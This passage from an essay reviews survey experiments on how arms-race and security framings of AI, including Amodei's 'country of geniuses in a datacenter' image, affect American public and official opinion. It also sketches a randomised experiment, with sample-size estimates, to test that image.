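GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an early experiment on security language about AI. All 2,000 American participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A quarter read nothing more. The second group also read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, which quoted a leaked memo about a Chinese "21st Century Manhattan Project". The third group read that a race could end in catastrophic war, with a warning from Elon Musk.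 The last group read the same warning with a more hopeful quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking.

The messages changed people's answers very little. In GovAI's *Appendix B*, 49% of people shown no extra text agreed that America should invest more in military AI, compared with 48% after the nationalist argument, 46% after Musk's warning and 50% after Hawking's. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. GovAI describes it as a 27% decrease in agreement, which can't mean percentage points, since the share who agreed fell by only three. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average answer fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or roughly 30%, mostly because more people disagreed.

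The nationalist argument didn't increase support for military AI, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that talk of a race will start one. But even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how people would have responded if nobody had mentioned one. The experiment also took place before most people had used a chatbot. Participants who wanted more military AI were about as likely as everyone else to want cooperation with China, so they didn't see the two policies as alternatives.

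A rival's actions may matter more than how someone describes them. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI, but 53% would if other countries developed them first. That 14-point difference comes from asking about two different situations, so it doesn't measure framing, but it does suggest that Amodei's image would most affect people who come to believe that a rival country of geniuses is coming.

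Recent studies of other messages cast some doubt on whether a security framing is the best way to reach the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least potential in every demographic group. If the same holds for Amodei's essay, the forecast about office jobs will have moved more people than the image of 50 million geniuses.

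In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters eight questions about government oversight of AI. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 59% supported testing the most capable models for national security, the lowest support among the eight questions. The highest was 78%. The questions also proposed different policies, and some made people choose between two options while others asked only for support or opposition, so the difference can't be attributed to the words "national security."

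*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the contrast between Amodei's first two essays. The researchers told some of their 2,142 American participants about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. By analogy, Amodei's 2024 essay may have made some readers less willing to regulate AI, though curing cancer is a very different subject from energy use.

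Surveys of the metaphors people choose for themselves are less useful for showing whether framing changes opinions. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and found that people who called it a "thief" tended to trust it less. But they may have chosen the word because they already distrusted AI.

Amodei's intended readers include officials, who may react differently from the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that opened on 30 April 2026, soon after the announcement of Mythos. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI was already at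 or above what they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. Some real practitioners therefore share the imaginary adviser's concern, but the survey doesn't show whether Amodei's image influenced them.

### An experiment on the country of geniuses

No published experiment seems to have tested this image. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* uses perhaps the most similar scenario. It puts the respondent in charge of a state whose advisers report that a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself and will soon control China's military. The advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike, and the respondent decides whether to authorise it. Amodei, by contrast, doesn't specify where the country is and asks the reader to work out the advice.

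A fair test could use the fact that Amodei gave the same definition of powerful AI in 2024 and 2026 but asked a different question each time. Everyone would read the six properties in the definition, then a random half would get the 2024 question and the other half the 2026 question. Within each half, some would read the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the rest a plain description.

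| | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "Millions of copies of one AI model" |
|---|---|---|
| What could it solve, and how fast? | Group A | Group B |
| What should a security adviser worry about? | Group C | Group D |

Comparing C with A would show the effect of changing the question when the image is present, and comparing D with B would show the effect when it is absent. If the two differences were equal, the question would account for the whole effect, and Amodei could have alarmed people just as much without the image of a country.

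The text would have to leave out the line about the most serious threat in a century, because people might agree with that explicit claim simply because a well-known expert made it. Leaving out Amodei's name would also help, since many Americans now have an opinion of Anthropic. The crime metaphors worked only when they came first, so all four groups should read a neutral page of AI news after the question, which could then affect how they interpret the news.

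Before any of this, the researchers should ask a separate group what a government ought to do about a literal new country of 50 million geniuses. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did the equivalent with 28 people, who all wanted to capture a literal beast and to trace the source of a literal virus. People may not agree in the same way about a country. If some would spy on it and others would trade with it or send an ambassador, the image implies no particular policy until someone adds a question.

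The participants would then rank policies such as chip controls, military AI, domestic safety tests, a treaty with China and funding for medical research. Beforehand, but in the same month, a separate group should rate which policies fit which question, to avoid another dispute like the one over how to classify neighbourhood watch.

The crime studies suggest planning for a small effect. If about half the people support a policy, an experiment needs about 3.9/d² people in each of two groups to detect a true difference d four times out of five. That is about 120 per group for a difference of 18 points, but nearly 1,600 for 5 points. With four groups, about 3,100 people in total would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of the question, but finding out whether the image changes that effect by 5 points would take about 12,500. Real security officials are much scarcer, and an experiment on 111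 of them, in two equal groups, would reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

If the adviser's question raised support for chip controls and military AI but not for safety tests at home, that would be good evidence that the question turns people's attention abroad. If support rose for all three, the question would just have made readers more alarmed, which is what Amodei says he wants. Either result would only measure people's views a few minutes after reading one page, so the researchers should ask again a month later. They could also show some participants Gizmodo's reminder that Anthropic is the one building the "country of geniuses". Those participants' answers would show how much of the effect depended on imagining the country abroad.
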